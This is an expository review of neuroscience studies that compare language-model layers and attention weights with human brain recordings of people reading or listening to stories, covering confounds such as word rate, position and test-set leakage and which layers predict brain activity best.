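Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues worked out how an untrained GPT2-XL encodes position and sentence length. The network adds a random vector for each position to its input, and these vectors are the same for every passage, so all first sentences have somewhat similar representations. Sentence length enters through the nonlinear function in the first feed-forward block, which turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a slightly positive average. If that average is 0.1 and the researcher sums over tokens, a ten-token sentence gives 1 and a twenty-token sentence gives 2, so the regression can recover the length. With contiguous splits, position and word rate accounted for over 98 per cent of the variance that the untrained network explained in each dataset.

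Untrained networks also predict responses to longer stories, but for an additional reason. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince* and held out whole scanning runs. Random word vectors reached an average correlation of about 0.063 in the most responsive quarter of the voxels. Random vectors don't encode what words mean, but each word has the same vector every time it occurs, so the regression can learn the typical response to that word and apply it in a new run. Untrained transformers did worse than random vectors, probably because they mix each word with its neighbours, which makes the word harder to identify. Trained transformers did best of all. It is therefore useful to measure how much a network improves on an untrained copy of itself.

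The number of features also matters, because one layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600, while the two Pereira2018 experiments have only 384 and 243 sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues used ordinary least squares regression, which doesn't penalize large weights. With more features than sentences, such a regression can usually fit the training data perfectly, even if the data are noise. Fitting noise doesn't help it predict a new passage, and usually makes its predictions worse. With shuffled splits, however, the fitted noise includes slow fluctuations that continue into the test sentences.

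A large feature set is at a disadvantage when the splits are contiguous and there are few sentences. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting may lower language models' scores relative to those of simple features, so the small remainders in their tables are probably underestimates.

Parra tested whether the size of the data could explain earlier results by reducing the fMRI data to 50 components, which left the scores almost unchanged. But this reduces only the number of brain measurements to predict and does not reduce the number of model features. Parra's description of the five 80/20 splits also does not mention keeping the sentences of a passage together, so some test sentences may have had neighbours in the training set.

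### Picking the winner on the test data

Researchers usually test many layers or attention heads and report the best one. If they choose it using the same data they use to score it, chance inflates the reported score.

Take a ten-minute test run of 400 TRs. If two series have nothing to do with each other but each has a correlation of 0.8 between successive values, the correlation between them typically strays from zero by

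$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{400} \times \frac{1 + 0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2}} \approx 0.107$$

Suppose a researcher tries all 144 attention heads of BERT-base on one parcel, and none has any real relation to it. The largest of 144 independent, normally distributed values lies on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head would show a correlation of about 0.28, higher than the score that won the Algonauts challenge. The best of 12 unrelated layers would reach about 0.17.

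The actual inflation is smaller, because the layers and heads of one network resemble each other and many test sets are longer than ten minutes. Averaging over a thousand parcels reduces the inflation if the same head is used for all of them, but not if the researcher picks the best head for each parcel, since every parcel's score is then inflated. Researchers can avoid this by choosing layers and heads on separate validation data and using the test data only once.

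Schrimpf and colleagues reported each model's best layer, although they also checked the choice on separate data. Hadidi and colleagues also chose the best layer on the test data, for consistency with the earlier work, and tried 48 settings for the simple features to match the 48 layers of GPT2-XL. Their results were nearly identical when they chose on validation data instead, so choosing on the test data probably matters less here than shuffling does.

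A fixed analysis choice can also favour some models. For the Pereira2018 dataset, Schrimpf and colleagues represented each sentence by its last token, which is always a full stop. When Hadidi and colleagues used this method, models that draw only on earlier words did significantly better than models that draw on both earlier and later words in 51.1 per cent of comparisons. When they averaged or summed over all the tokens instead, the figure was below 10 per cent.

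### What survives stricter tests

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. Even within these, GPT2-XL predicted responses to the Pereira2018 passages significantly better than position, word rate and static word vectors combined when the researchers represented each sentence by its last token or by the sum of all its tokens.

Nastase's main objection is that these datasets are small and unusual. They have ten, five and five participants, and much of the text is short and simple, which makes it hard to measure what context adds to a language model. Schrimpf and colleagues had also selected voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonwords, and such voxels may respond strongly to every sentence but vary little with its meaning. The objections are reasonable, and the published version of the study lists most of them as limitations.

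Evidence from longer stories is more favourable to language models. Binhuraib and colleagues compared features from two small language models with word rate, static word vectors, and features from speech-recognition and other audio networks. They used trimmed contiguous splits or a separate test story, and the language models best predicted responses in the brain's language network in all three datasets. Word rate alone therefore can't explain the match. However, they scored each feature set separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the language models' success overlaps with that of the simpler features.

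Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, studied 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French and tested their encoding models on held-out segments. BERT models predicted activity in similar regions in all three languages. Their hidden states explained some variance that static word vectors missed, but did not consistently predict better than those vectors. The match between language models and the brain during stories is therefore real, but much of it seems to come from the individual words.

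There is little direct evidence for films. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, tested eight small language models on electrode recordings from ten people watching films and from people listening to a podcast, and on magnetic recordings from people listening to stories. The controls included random features of the same size, random features equally smooth over time, and the real features shifted in time. To pass, a combination of model, layer and language-related quantity had to beat both the simple features and the strongest of the matched controls. Of 432 combinations, 67 passed, with 38 in the film data, 29 in the podcast data and none in the magnetic recordings.

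This is only weak support for the language models. Some of the 432 combinations could pass by chance, and the average correlation for the film viewers was 0.0058, with a confidence interval that includes zero. On average, the language models also scored 0.067 below the strongest control, but that gap is biased against them because the strongest of many noisy controls owes part of its score to chance. When Jia compared the models with one type of control at a time, they were no better than four of the five types and only marginally better than the fifth, the time-shifted features. With scores so close to zero, we can't tell whether the language models add nothing during films or the analysis was too insensitive to detect what they add.

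### Checks for reading a brain score

- **Test material.** Look for a separate scanning run, story or film. A phrase such as "five-fold cross-validation" is not enough, because only one of the eight studies that Hadidi and colleagues identified as using shuffled splits clearly said so.
- **Scaling.** Researchers should standardise the features using the training data alone. Nastase noticed that the preprint by Hadidi and colleagues had used all the data, and the published version corrects this.
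- **Simple features.** Word rate, sound, time since the start of the run and, for a film, basic visual features should be in the same regression as the language model, with their own penalties.
- **Untrained copy.** The score of the same network with random weights shows how much of the match comes from training.
- **Choices.** If a paper reports the best layer, head or pooling method, check that the researchers chose it on data other than the test data.
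- **Raw correlation.** Multiply the brain score by the noise ceiling. A score of 100 per cent with a ceiling of 0.17 is a correlation of 0.17.
- **People.** An effect that is significant in thousands of voxels may still come from only a few participants, so check that it holds from person to person.

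## Which layers of a language model fit the brain best?

A curve of accuracy against layer depth is informative only if the test material is properly separate from the training material, as the reversal in Hadidi and colleagues' layer scores showed. Studies of longer stories mostly find that accuracy rises over the first layers, peaks in the middle or somewhat later, and dips before the output.

*Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (He and Toyoizumi, 2023) measured how accuracy varied across the 12 layers of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The brain data came from people listening to stories in the Narratives dataset. He and Toyoizumi reduced each layer's 768 numbers to 20 principal components, fitted a ridge regression, and averaged its accuracy over all voxels.

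| Layer of OPT-125m | Average accuracy | Share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0268 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.0352 | 82% |
| 9 | 0.0429 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.0403 | 94% |

These correlations are low partly because the average includes many voxels that hardly respond to speech. The climb is much larger than the dip. Layer 1 reaches 62 per cent of the best score, although its hidden state is mostly the word itself plus what one round of attention has added. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the match comes from individual words.

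Accuracy can fall much more in the late layers of other models. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used the LeBel story recordings, tested on held-out stories, and included only voxels in the language network. GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0.195 at layer 4 to 0.304 at layer 24, then fell to 0.198 at layer 44, about the same as at layer 4.

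### Where the peak falls

Layer numbers are hard to compare between models because networks differ in length. Layer 9 is near the end of OPT-125m but near the beginning of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, so researchers usually compare relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports peaks for two more models, using recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. All results in the table are for spoken stories in English.

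| Model | Best layer | Layers in total | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 9 | 12 | 75% | He and Toyoizumi |
| OPT-1.3b | 17 | 24 | 71% | Cheng and Antonello |
| Pythia-6.9b | 13 | 32 | 41% | Cheng and Antonello |
| GPT-2 XL | 20 to 24 | 48 | 42–50% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 to 16 | 32 | 38–50% | Guo and colleagues |

The term "middle layers" covers depths from just over a third to three quarters of the way through a network. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025 and found that intermediate layers tend to fit best, with many exceptions. They advise treating the effect of depth as a qualitative pattern because the studies differ in metrics, datasets and procedures.

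Some of the variation in which layer fits best comes from training. In their scaling study, Antonello and colleagues found that LLaMA models peaked in relatively early layers and then declined slowly, while OPT models peaked about three quarters of the way through. They suggest that LLaMA's larger training set explains the difference. Cheng and Antonello found some support for this, since the best layer moved earlier as their models became larger and trained for longer.

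The best layer also depends on the type of network. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the words. When researchers use only the encoder, accuracy keeps rising to its last layer. That layer is the middle of the whole model, so Whisper may still fit the pattern of middle layers predicting best. Video models are a clearer exception. In a study of people watching the CNeuroMod films, the models' accuracy fell steadily from early to deep layers. The visual cortex responds to details of the picture that early layers retain and deeper ones may discard, so accuracy averaged over the cortex can peak in an early layer even if a later layer best predicts the language areas.

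The middle-layer peak is not limited to stories, though the stimulus has some effect. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) estimated a separate brain response to each sentence of *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, and intermediate layers predicted these responses best in most of its 14 models. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) also reports middle-layer peaks when people saw a concept as a sentence, a cloud of related words or a picture. The input layer, which represents each word without its context, did worse than the middle layers for sentences, but the gap was smaller for word clouds and pictures. A word cloud has no grammar, so the later layers have less to compute.

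### Do late layers specialise in the next word?

The usual explanation for the dip is that these models are trained to predict the next word, so their last layers must arrange information for that prediction. After a model reads "I read the letter and burned", the output step uses its final hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next word, perhaps favouring "it" or "the". A middle layer has more freedom to represent what has happened, for instance that somebody destroyed a document. A listener's brain presumably responds more to what has happened than to a ranked list of next words.

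Cheng and Antonello tested this by training a linear mapping at each layer to predict the next token from the hidden state. A lower error means the hidden state contains more information about the next token that a linear mapping can use. In OPT-1.3b, the error began to fall sharply at layer 17, the same layer that best predicted brain responses. Cheng and Antonello conclude that the network works in two phases, first building an abstract description of the text and then using it to predict the next token. They found the same change in OPT models of other sizes, but it was more gradual in Pythia.

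*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) extended the test to six text models and three speech models, and added electrode recordings from nine people who heard a half-hour podcast. In every text model, the last layer was best at predicting the next word, but the layer that best fitted the brain was 40 to 70 per cent of the way through. If the ability to predict the next word produced the match, the last layer should have fitted the brain best. This is a good argument against a simple link between next-word prediction and brain fit within one network, but it leaves open whether training on next-word prediction creates the useful middle layers.

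Guo and colleagues studied what the layers contain using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In GPT-2 XL, the autoencoders turned each hidden state's 1,600 numbers into 16,384 features, with about 50 active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, which makes it easier to label. GPT-4 sorted the features into types, and two graduate students checked 500 per layer.

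Features for particular words were most common at the input, where they made up 55 per cent. Features for meaning peaked at layer 24, with 41 per cent, and features related to the certainty of the next-word guess peaked at layer 44, with 37 per cent. The fit to the brain followed the features for meaning:

| Layer of GPT-2 XL | All features | Meaning only | Particular words only | Next-word guess only |
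|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.043 |
| 24 | 0.304 | 0.285 | 0.019 | 0.087 |
| 44 | 0.198 | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.098 |

At layer 24, meaning features alone reached 94 per cent of the full accuracy, but an equally large random selection of features still reached 65 per cent (0.198). The labels are also a weak point, because GPT-4 and the students disagreed about 14 per cent of the features they both labelled, and a label such as "meaning" is broad. Still, meaning features gave higher accuracy than next-word features even at layer 44, where next-word features were most common, as the specialisation account predicts.

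Evidence from conversation points the same way. Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026), in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, analysed fMRI from seven Japanese speakers who talked with a partner outside the scanner. They erased one kind of information at a time from the hidden states of a Llama model, using a method that removes whatever a linear regression could read out about it, and then refitted the encoding models. These are the percentage drops in accuracy, averaged over the cortex, for speech the participants heard:

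| Erased information | Layer 1 | Layer 13 | Layer 26 | Layer 32 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the utterance | 28 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Which words it contained | 79 | 34 | 44 | 38 |
| Parts of speech | 75 | 30 | 39 | 33 |
| Purpose, such as asking or agreeing | 76 | 31 | 43 | 37 |

Layer 13 lost less accuracy in predicting brain activity than the other layers did when Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino erased information about words, parts of speech or the purpose of an utterance. It therefore seems to contain more predictive information that can't be reduced to these labels. But these kinds of information overlap heavily. Erasing an utterance's purpose also erases much about its words. For example, an utterance that signals agreement is usually short and uses a few standard words.

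López-Cardona and colleagues also describe work outside neuroscience in which intermediate layers outperformed final layers by up to 16 per cent on 32 text-processing tasks. Intermediate layers thus appear to be more useful for many purposes, and predicting brain activity may be just one of them.

### Intrinsic dimension

"Abstract" and "general" are vague terms, so Cheng and Antonello measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its hidden states vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. Likewise, the hidden states of a layer with 4,096 numbers per token may vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

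The simplest way to estimate this uses distances between neighbouring points. For each hidden state, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest, and take the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points are spread evenly on a small scale, the ratio has the probability density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{\mu^{d+1}}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Under this density the average of $\ln \mu$ is $1/d$, so the estimate of $d$ is one divided by the average log ratio. An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.02 gives 50. In other words, the more directions there are, the closer the first and second neighbours are to being equally far away. Cheng and Antonello used a version that compares more distant neighbours, because noise easily distorts the shortest distances. They applied it to 10,000 random twenty-word passages from the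 Pile, a large text collection, so the result describes a layer in general and doesn't depend on the stories played in the scanner.

Intrinsic dimension and brain accuracy rose and fell similarly over the layers. For four text models, the correlation between the two curves, averaged over voxels, was between 0.85 and 0.96. Cheng and colleagues also compared intrinsic dimension with next-word error in the larger set of models. In a joint regression on the fMRI results, an increase of one standard deviation in intrinsic dimension went with an increase of 0.63 standard deviations in brain accuracy, and next-word error had almost no effect. In the electrode data, both had an effect, but that of intrinsic dimension was about four times as large.

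Any two smooth curves that peak in the middle will correlate strongly, whatever causes them, and neighbouring layers are far from independent data points. The evidence from training is therefore more persuasive than the correlation. Neither peak was present in the early checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b. Both emerged during training and eventually settled at layer 13, so the peak is a product of learning and can't simply follow from a layer's position in the network.

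A few models did not fit the pattern. The correlation was only 0.33 for the smallest Pythia model and −0.14 for the base version of WavLM, a speech model that matched the brain mainly in the auditory cortex.

### An intervention and a control

A layer with a high intrinsic dimension could predict brain responses well because it represents a lot about the text, or because the high dimension itself gives the regression more to choose from. Cheng and colleagues tested the second possibility with features that contain no knowledge of language. They assigned each word a random vector, passed it through sine functions, and scaled the output to vary the intrinsic dimension. Accuracy rose with dimension but levelled off at about 0.04 once the dimension passed 150. Layers of trained models with a lower intrinsic dimension exceeded 0.1, so high dimension is not enough for accurate prediction. Cheng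 and colleagues also call it necessary, but this experiment could not show that, because none of the random features contained knowledge of language.

They also ran an intervention, which is rare in this literature. They retrained layer 9 of the base version of WavLM to predict the fMRI responses of individual listeners. For each of the three listeners, the retrained layer predicted brain responses better, contained more information about meaning, and had a higher intrinsic dimension.

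This is good evidence that training a speech model to fit brain responses adds information about meaning, but weaker evidence about why the middle layers of text models fit best. The researchers chose the model whose match depended most on basic properties of sound, so it had the most to gain from learning about meaning, whereas a text model already represents meaning. They also changed brain fit and measured the effect on abstraction, rather than the reverse. To show that abstraction causes the fit, researchers would have to add or remove abstract information in a text model's middle layers while leaving the rest alone. The erasure experiment on conversations is a step in that direction, although it used labels for words and utterances, which are not very abstract.

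### Local detail and long context

A second explanation concerns how far back a layer draws information. To follow "burned it", a listener needs the words just heard and the letter's role in the plot, which may go back several minutes. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, tested whether middle layers are best at combining both kinds of information. They used data from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, and five language models with one to two billion weights each.

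They ran the text through each model with context windows from a single word to 640 words. With only one word there was no middle-layer advantage, which makes sense because the network has nothing to combine. With longer windows the middle layers did better than both early and late ones, and their accuracy kept rising up to 640 words. Proietti and colleagues then used variance partitioning to compare features from the same layers with a 5-word and a 640-word window:

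- In early layers, the two windows mostly explained the same variance. These layers seem to use nearby words even when more are available.
- In middle layers, the long window explained the largest share on its own.
- In late layers, the short window explained the largest share on its own. When these layers received 640 words, they apparently lost local detail that they kept when they received only five.

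These results fit the idea that middle layers balance local detail with long context, but they also fit the idea that layers become specialised for predicting the next word. A specialised layer can drop details of the recent text that no longer affect the prediction, while the brain may still be responding to them. The two explanations may well describe the same process, and this experiment can't distinguish them. The comparison also uses shares of the explained variance, so one part's share can change in a layer because another part has grown or shrunk.

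One of the five models, Mamba, is a state-space model, which carries a running summary from word to word and has no attention heads. Its alignment with the brain did not differ significantly from that of the transformers, so this pattern does not require attention, at least in small models and with a single chapter of reading.

### Does layer order match cortical order?

The cortex also processes speech in stages. The auditory cortex responds to sounds, and regions further along respond to words, sentences and plots. Several researchers have proposed that a network's layers follow the same order, with early layers predicting regions near the start of the pathway and deep layers predicting those further on. This claim is much stronger than the claim that middle layers predict best, because it implies that the network and the brain go through similar stages.

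He and Toyoizumi looked for a hierarchy within a single layer, because middle-to-late layers often predict both simple and advanced brain regions best. They added noise to layer 4 of OPT-125m and measured how strongly it affected each of the 20 principal components of layer 9. Components influenced by many parts of layer 4 were better at predicting regions whose activity changes slowly, which tend to be the more advanced ones, while components influenced by few parts were better at predicting fast-changing regions. A possible simpler explanation for this result is that the components with many influences themselves change slowly over a story, which would make them better at predicting slow regions whatever information they contain.

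Timing is a more direct test, but fMRI is too slow to measure it. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second but locates their sources poorly. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For nine layers in each model, the researchers found how long after the start of a word the layer best matched the brain recording. Deeper layers matched later moments. Averaged over nine language models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99, and untrained networks showed no such order. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, had argued for the same kind of order.

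A correlation of 0.99 over nine points means that the order is very regular, but it doesn't show how far apart the moments are or that the brain performs the same operations as the network. Raugel and colleagues also found that the order depends on model size, context length and the type of model. In the Pythia family, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest model, where it was not significant, to 0.96 in the largest. With Llama-3.2 3B, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. The order was much weaker in BERT than in models that use only earlier words.

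Alternatively, deep layers may match later brain responses because they already contain a guess about the next word. The listener hears that word a few hundred milliseconds later, so the match would appear even if the brain went through no comparable sequence of steps. Raugel and colleagues divided words into four groups by how predictable each word was. The order was strong for both the most expected words (0.92) and the most surprising (0.83), and the difference in timing between them was not significant. But the groups were based on the predictability of the word itself, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of the word after it.

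Yang and colleagues found little sign of a hierarchy in their fMRI study of *The Little Prince*. They divided the brain into 416 regions and compared every pair of layers in multilingual BERT. Most pairs did not differ significantly in most regions. The hidden states did change from layer to layer, so near-identical features don't explain this result.

They also recorded which layer predicted each region best. Early layers predicted best in part of the temporal lobe in Mandarin, in frontal regions in English and in occipital regions in French, which doesn't follow any known order of language processing. Within a language, these preferences were quite stable when the researchers resampled the listeners, with 88 to 92 per cent agreement, but the stable regions differed between languages. Everyone in a language group heard the same audiobook, so a pattern that is stable across listeners could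 still come from the quirks of that recording.

Intrinsic dimension was no better an explanation, since it peaked at layer 10 of 12, later than brain accuracy did. However, Yang and colleagues measured it on the story's own tokens, while Cheng and Antonello used random passages from a large collection, and the two studies used different types of model. BERT's accuracy also varied little across layers, which leaves less for any layer property to explain. López-Cardona and colleagues note that models like BERT generally have more uniform layers.

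The two sides partly tested different things. Yang and colleagues gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. In the MEG work, the order was weakest with short contexts and with models like BERT. But Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Mistral on the English story. GPT-2's results were similarly flat across layers. Mistral's layers differed more, but only in some regions and without a steady progression from simple to advanced regions. Averaging over large regions and several seconds of blood flow may also hide finer differences.

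There is better support for a coarser distinction between the auditory cortex and the language areas. Cheng and colleagues found that voxels near the primary auditory cortex did not share the language areas' preference for middle layers. In the conversation study, accuracy for heard speech was high in the auditory cortex at every layer and tended to rise again near the output, where the network returns to choosing specific words. The two regions do seem to differ, but fMRI doesn't show a sequence of layers that matches successive stages of the cortex.

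### Picking layers for films

Most of these curves come from experiments with stories, and studies that predict brain responses to whole films rarely test every layer of every network. Scholz and colleagues used only four layers of Llama. In VIBE, Schad and colleagues averaged the last four layers, a simple method that avoids choosing a single layer for every parcel.

Judging by the story results, the last four layers are not the obvious choice. In a 32-layer model like Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 29 to 32, but accuracy for stories peaked at layers 12 to 16. For GPT-2 XL, accuracy at layer 44 was about a third lower than at layer 24. Using late layers probably hurts a film model less, because their hidden states keep some of the information from the middle layers, and the network trained on top can reweight it. Sound and pictures also supply much of the accuracy for films, so a weaker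 text feature may lower the overall score only slightly.

It is safer to take layers from several depths and choose between them during fitting. This matters more for video networks, whose accuracy on films fell with depth, so we can't use the text curve to choose their layers. The best layer for the visual cortex may also be a poor choice for the temporal lobe.

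## Do attention weights predict anything that hidden states do not?

Attention weights sometimes seem to predict fMRI responses that hidden states do not, but the evidence is limited and comes from stories and single sentences rather than films. One study of story reading found patches of cortex where attention weights predicted responses better than hidden states did. A study of isolated sentences found that the weights predicted very little.

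### What the weights could add

In one sense they can add nothing, because the network computes them from the hidden states. Stack the hidden states that enter a layer as the rows of a matrix $H$, one row per token. A head's learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn them into queries and keys, so, leaving aside a rescaling step, the attention weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{H W_Q W_K^{\top} H^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

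Anyone who has $H$ and the two learned matrices can work out $A$ exactly.

But for each word, an encoding model usually receives only one row of $H$, the hidden state of that word, and it can only multiply those numbers by fixed weights and add them up. The match between "it" and "letter" depends on two rows. In BERT-base, this match is a sum of 768 × 768 = 589,824 terms, each the product of one number from the state of "it", one from the state of "letter", and a learned constant. A linear regression on the state of "it" includes none of these products.

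Suppose, for example, that a brain region responds only when the current word and the word before it are of the same kind (both people or both objects). If the two kinds are equally common and come in random order, neither word alone helps predict the response, because the region responds half the time either way. No weighted sum of the two helps either. An attention head whose queries and keys match for words of the same kind would give the previous word a high weight exactly when the region responds. That single attention weight would then predict a response that a linear model could not predict from both words' hidden states.

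In a real network the gap is probably much smaller. After the layer has run, the hidden state of "it" includes the outputs of all the heads, and the feed-forward blocks can compute such a match and store it in a form that a linear regression can use. The weights also leave out most of the content, since in our example the weight from "it" could stay at 0.65 if "letter" became "contract". So attention weights are most likely to help in regions that respond to how words relate to each other, and only if the network has not already made that relation explicit in the hidden state.

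### A fixed number of features per word

A regression needs the same columns for every word, but a ten-token line produces a ten-by-ten matrix in each head and a twenty-token line a twenty-by-twenty one. Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022), in *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, dealt with this by means of a sliding window. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* reuses their procedure and describes it step by step:

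1. Give the model 11 words, the current word and the ten before it.
2. In each head, average every column of the attention matrix, which gives the average weight each word received from the words in the window.
3. If the tokenizer split a word into pieces, add up the values of its pieces, so that there are 11 numbers per head.
4. Join the numbers from all heads and layers into one vector for the current word.

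The vector has 12 × 12 × 11 = 1,584 numbers for BERT-base or the smallest GPT-2, which have 12 layers of 12 heads. It has 32 × 32 × 11 = 11,264 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

The average has to run down the columns, because each row of an attention matrix adds up to 1 and so averages 1/11 whatever the text. But averaging the columns loses the information about which words attend to which. In a two-word window, for example, both column averages are 0.5 whether each word attends only to itself or only to the other word. The feature therefore shows which words in the window receive weight, but not which words the weight comes from.

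Position also affects the averages. In GPT-2 a word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so the oldest word in the window can receive weight from all eleven words, while the newest receives weight only from itself. The newest word's average therefore can't exceed 1/11, or about 0.09.

A further problem is that these features can contain the word rate. The 11 column averages of a head always add up to 1, because

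$$\sum_{j} \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i} A_{ij} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{j} A_{ij}\Big) = \frac{11}{11} = 1$$

If the researcher then sums the vectors of all the words in a TR, as *Explanations of Large Language Models* does, the 11 numbers from any head add up to the number of words in that TR. The regression can recover the word rate from a single head, even if the head has learned nothing. Attention weights therefore need a word-rate control at least as much as hidden states do.

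The window is also short. One story in that study has 957 words in seven minutes, so ten words take a little over four seconds. de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2022), in *Interpretability tools reveal what components of NLP models drive similarity*, give some support for a window of this length. They compared GPT-2 and BERT with fMRI recordings of people reading a story, and almost all layers matched the brain better with 8 to 12 words of earlier text than with none. Only the middle and higher layers improved further beyond 16 words. They also measured how important each word was to each head, and found that early layers relied mostly on the words just before the current one, while later layers drew on more of the text. A ten-word window probably captures most of what the early heads do but is too short for some of the later ones.

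### Six readers of stories

Lamarre and colleagues analysed fMRI recordings of six people reading stories in English. They gave the same text to BERT and GPT-2, extracted the attention weights and fitted an encoding model for every voxel. They compared the weights with lexical embeddings (static word vectors) and contextual embeddings (hidden states). The regressions also included low-level sensory features as nuisance regressors, so that responses to the appearance of the text would not inflate the results for any of the three feature sets.

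Attention weights predicted responses in much of the frontal and temporal cortex, including Broca's area in the frontal lobe, the superior temporal sulcus, the higher auditory cortex and a premotor area involved in speech. They did better than lexical embeddings in most of these areas and better than contextual embeddings in parts of them. The best predictions came from the middle layers, and BERT and GPT-2 gave similar results.

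Attention weights unsurprisingly predict better than lexical embeddings, which are fixed vectors with no information about the surrounding words. The cases where they predict better than hidden states are more interesting. Suppose attention weights alone explain 0.050 of the variance in a voxel and hidden states alone explain 0.040. A joint regression with enough data should explain at least 0.050, so the weights add at least 0.010 to what the hidden states explain. If the weights predicted worse than the hidden states, they might still add something, but we would need variance partitioning to detect it.

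The attention weights' advantage in some voxels could be due to chance. The researchers compared the feature sets voxel by voxel, and when two sets are about equally good, each will predict some voxels better. A poorly chosen hidden-state layer could also make the attention weights look better than they are. The advantage would be more convincing if it appeared in the same patches in all six readers and on a second set of stories.

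Lamarre and colleagues suggest that the patches where the weights predict better than the hidden states may be where the brain combines a word with its context. This is plausible, but the weights also reflect simpler features, such as where a sentence begins and how far back the last content word was. A region whose activity builds up over a sentence could track these features without doing anything like what an attention head does.

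### 243 isolated sentences

Parra used the second type of material, single sentences. Six people read the 243 sentences, which come from Pereira2018 and average 13 words. The data contain one brain image per sentence, not a continuous recording. Parra kept the most reliable 10 per cent of voxels in a set of language areas, fitted ridge regressions to predict each person's brain responses from each model, and divided the correlations by a noise ceiling of 0.32. Parra describes 19 models as text-trained, but the paper lists 16 trained on text and three trained on protein sequences. Half of the 16 use context in both directions, like BERT, and half use only earlier words, like GPT-2.

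Parra scored whole layers, the outputs of individual heads and the attention weights separately. Whole layers scored highest, reaching 0.46 in the BERT-like models and 0.65 in the others, with OPT-2.7b. These are presumably brain scores, because a raw correlation of 0.65 would be twice the ceiling. The raw correlations would then be about 0.15 and 0.21. Head outputs came second and attention weights last. In the BERT-like models, the attention weights scored low in every layer, with no consistent trend across layers. They did a little better in models that use only earlier words, mostly in clusters of heads in the deeper layers of OPT-2.7b and GPT-2 XL. Parra concludes that attention weights are only marginally relevant to the match with the brain.

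As a control, Parra set the position information to zero. The scores of head outputs then fell markedly in the BERT-like models and were low and flat in the others. The scores of attention weights depended less on position information. Restoring it raised them only slightly in the BERT-like models and moderately in the others, and again only in some heads. As a second control, Parra compared layers with the brain without fitting a regression, using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that reaches 1 when two systems arrange the same sentences in the same way. For OPT-2.7b it was between 0.61 and 0.87 in the final layers, depending on the reader. Without position information it fell to between 0.25 and 0.37 around layers 20 to 25. The position confound may account for some of this drop too.

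In the second control, Parra ran the sentences through the three protein models, which have a similar architecture and, like BERT, learned to fill in hidden tokens. They scored 0.03 or less, against 0.23 for the weakest text model. The protein models also have position information, so position alone doesn't seem to produce high scores. But the text models could pass this test easily, because a protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids and it can hardly represent an English sentence. An untrained copy of each text model, with the same vocabulary and number of features, would have been a harder control.

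### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every way that could matter, and part of their disagreement is only apparent. Lamarre and colleagues found that attention weights beat hidden states in some patches of cortex. Parra averaged the scores over all the selected voxels, which came from several regions, and lists this as a limitation. Both findings would be correct if, for example, the weights did better than hidden states in a tenth of the voxels and much worse in the rest, since their average score would then be clearly lower.

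The stimulus probably explains much of the remaining difference. In a story, attention heads can draw on earlier text at nearly every word, and the response to each stretch of text is a separate data point. With isolated sentences, a single brain image covers about 13 words, which blurs anything that changes from word to word, such as a verb linking back to its subject, into one value per voxel.

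The weights are also awkward features for whole sentences because their number depends on sentence length. A 13-word sentence, for example, gives each head a 13 × 13 matrix, or 169 weights. Parra's paper does not explain how these matrices became features of equal length. With any simple method, the weight from the fifth word to the second may connect a verb with its subject in one sentence and "of" with "the" in the next. In a sliding window, each column always has the same meaning, such as the weight received by the word three places back.

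There are also far fewer data points. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 194 sentences for training, which is few for estimating hundreds of weights per head.

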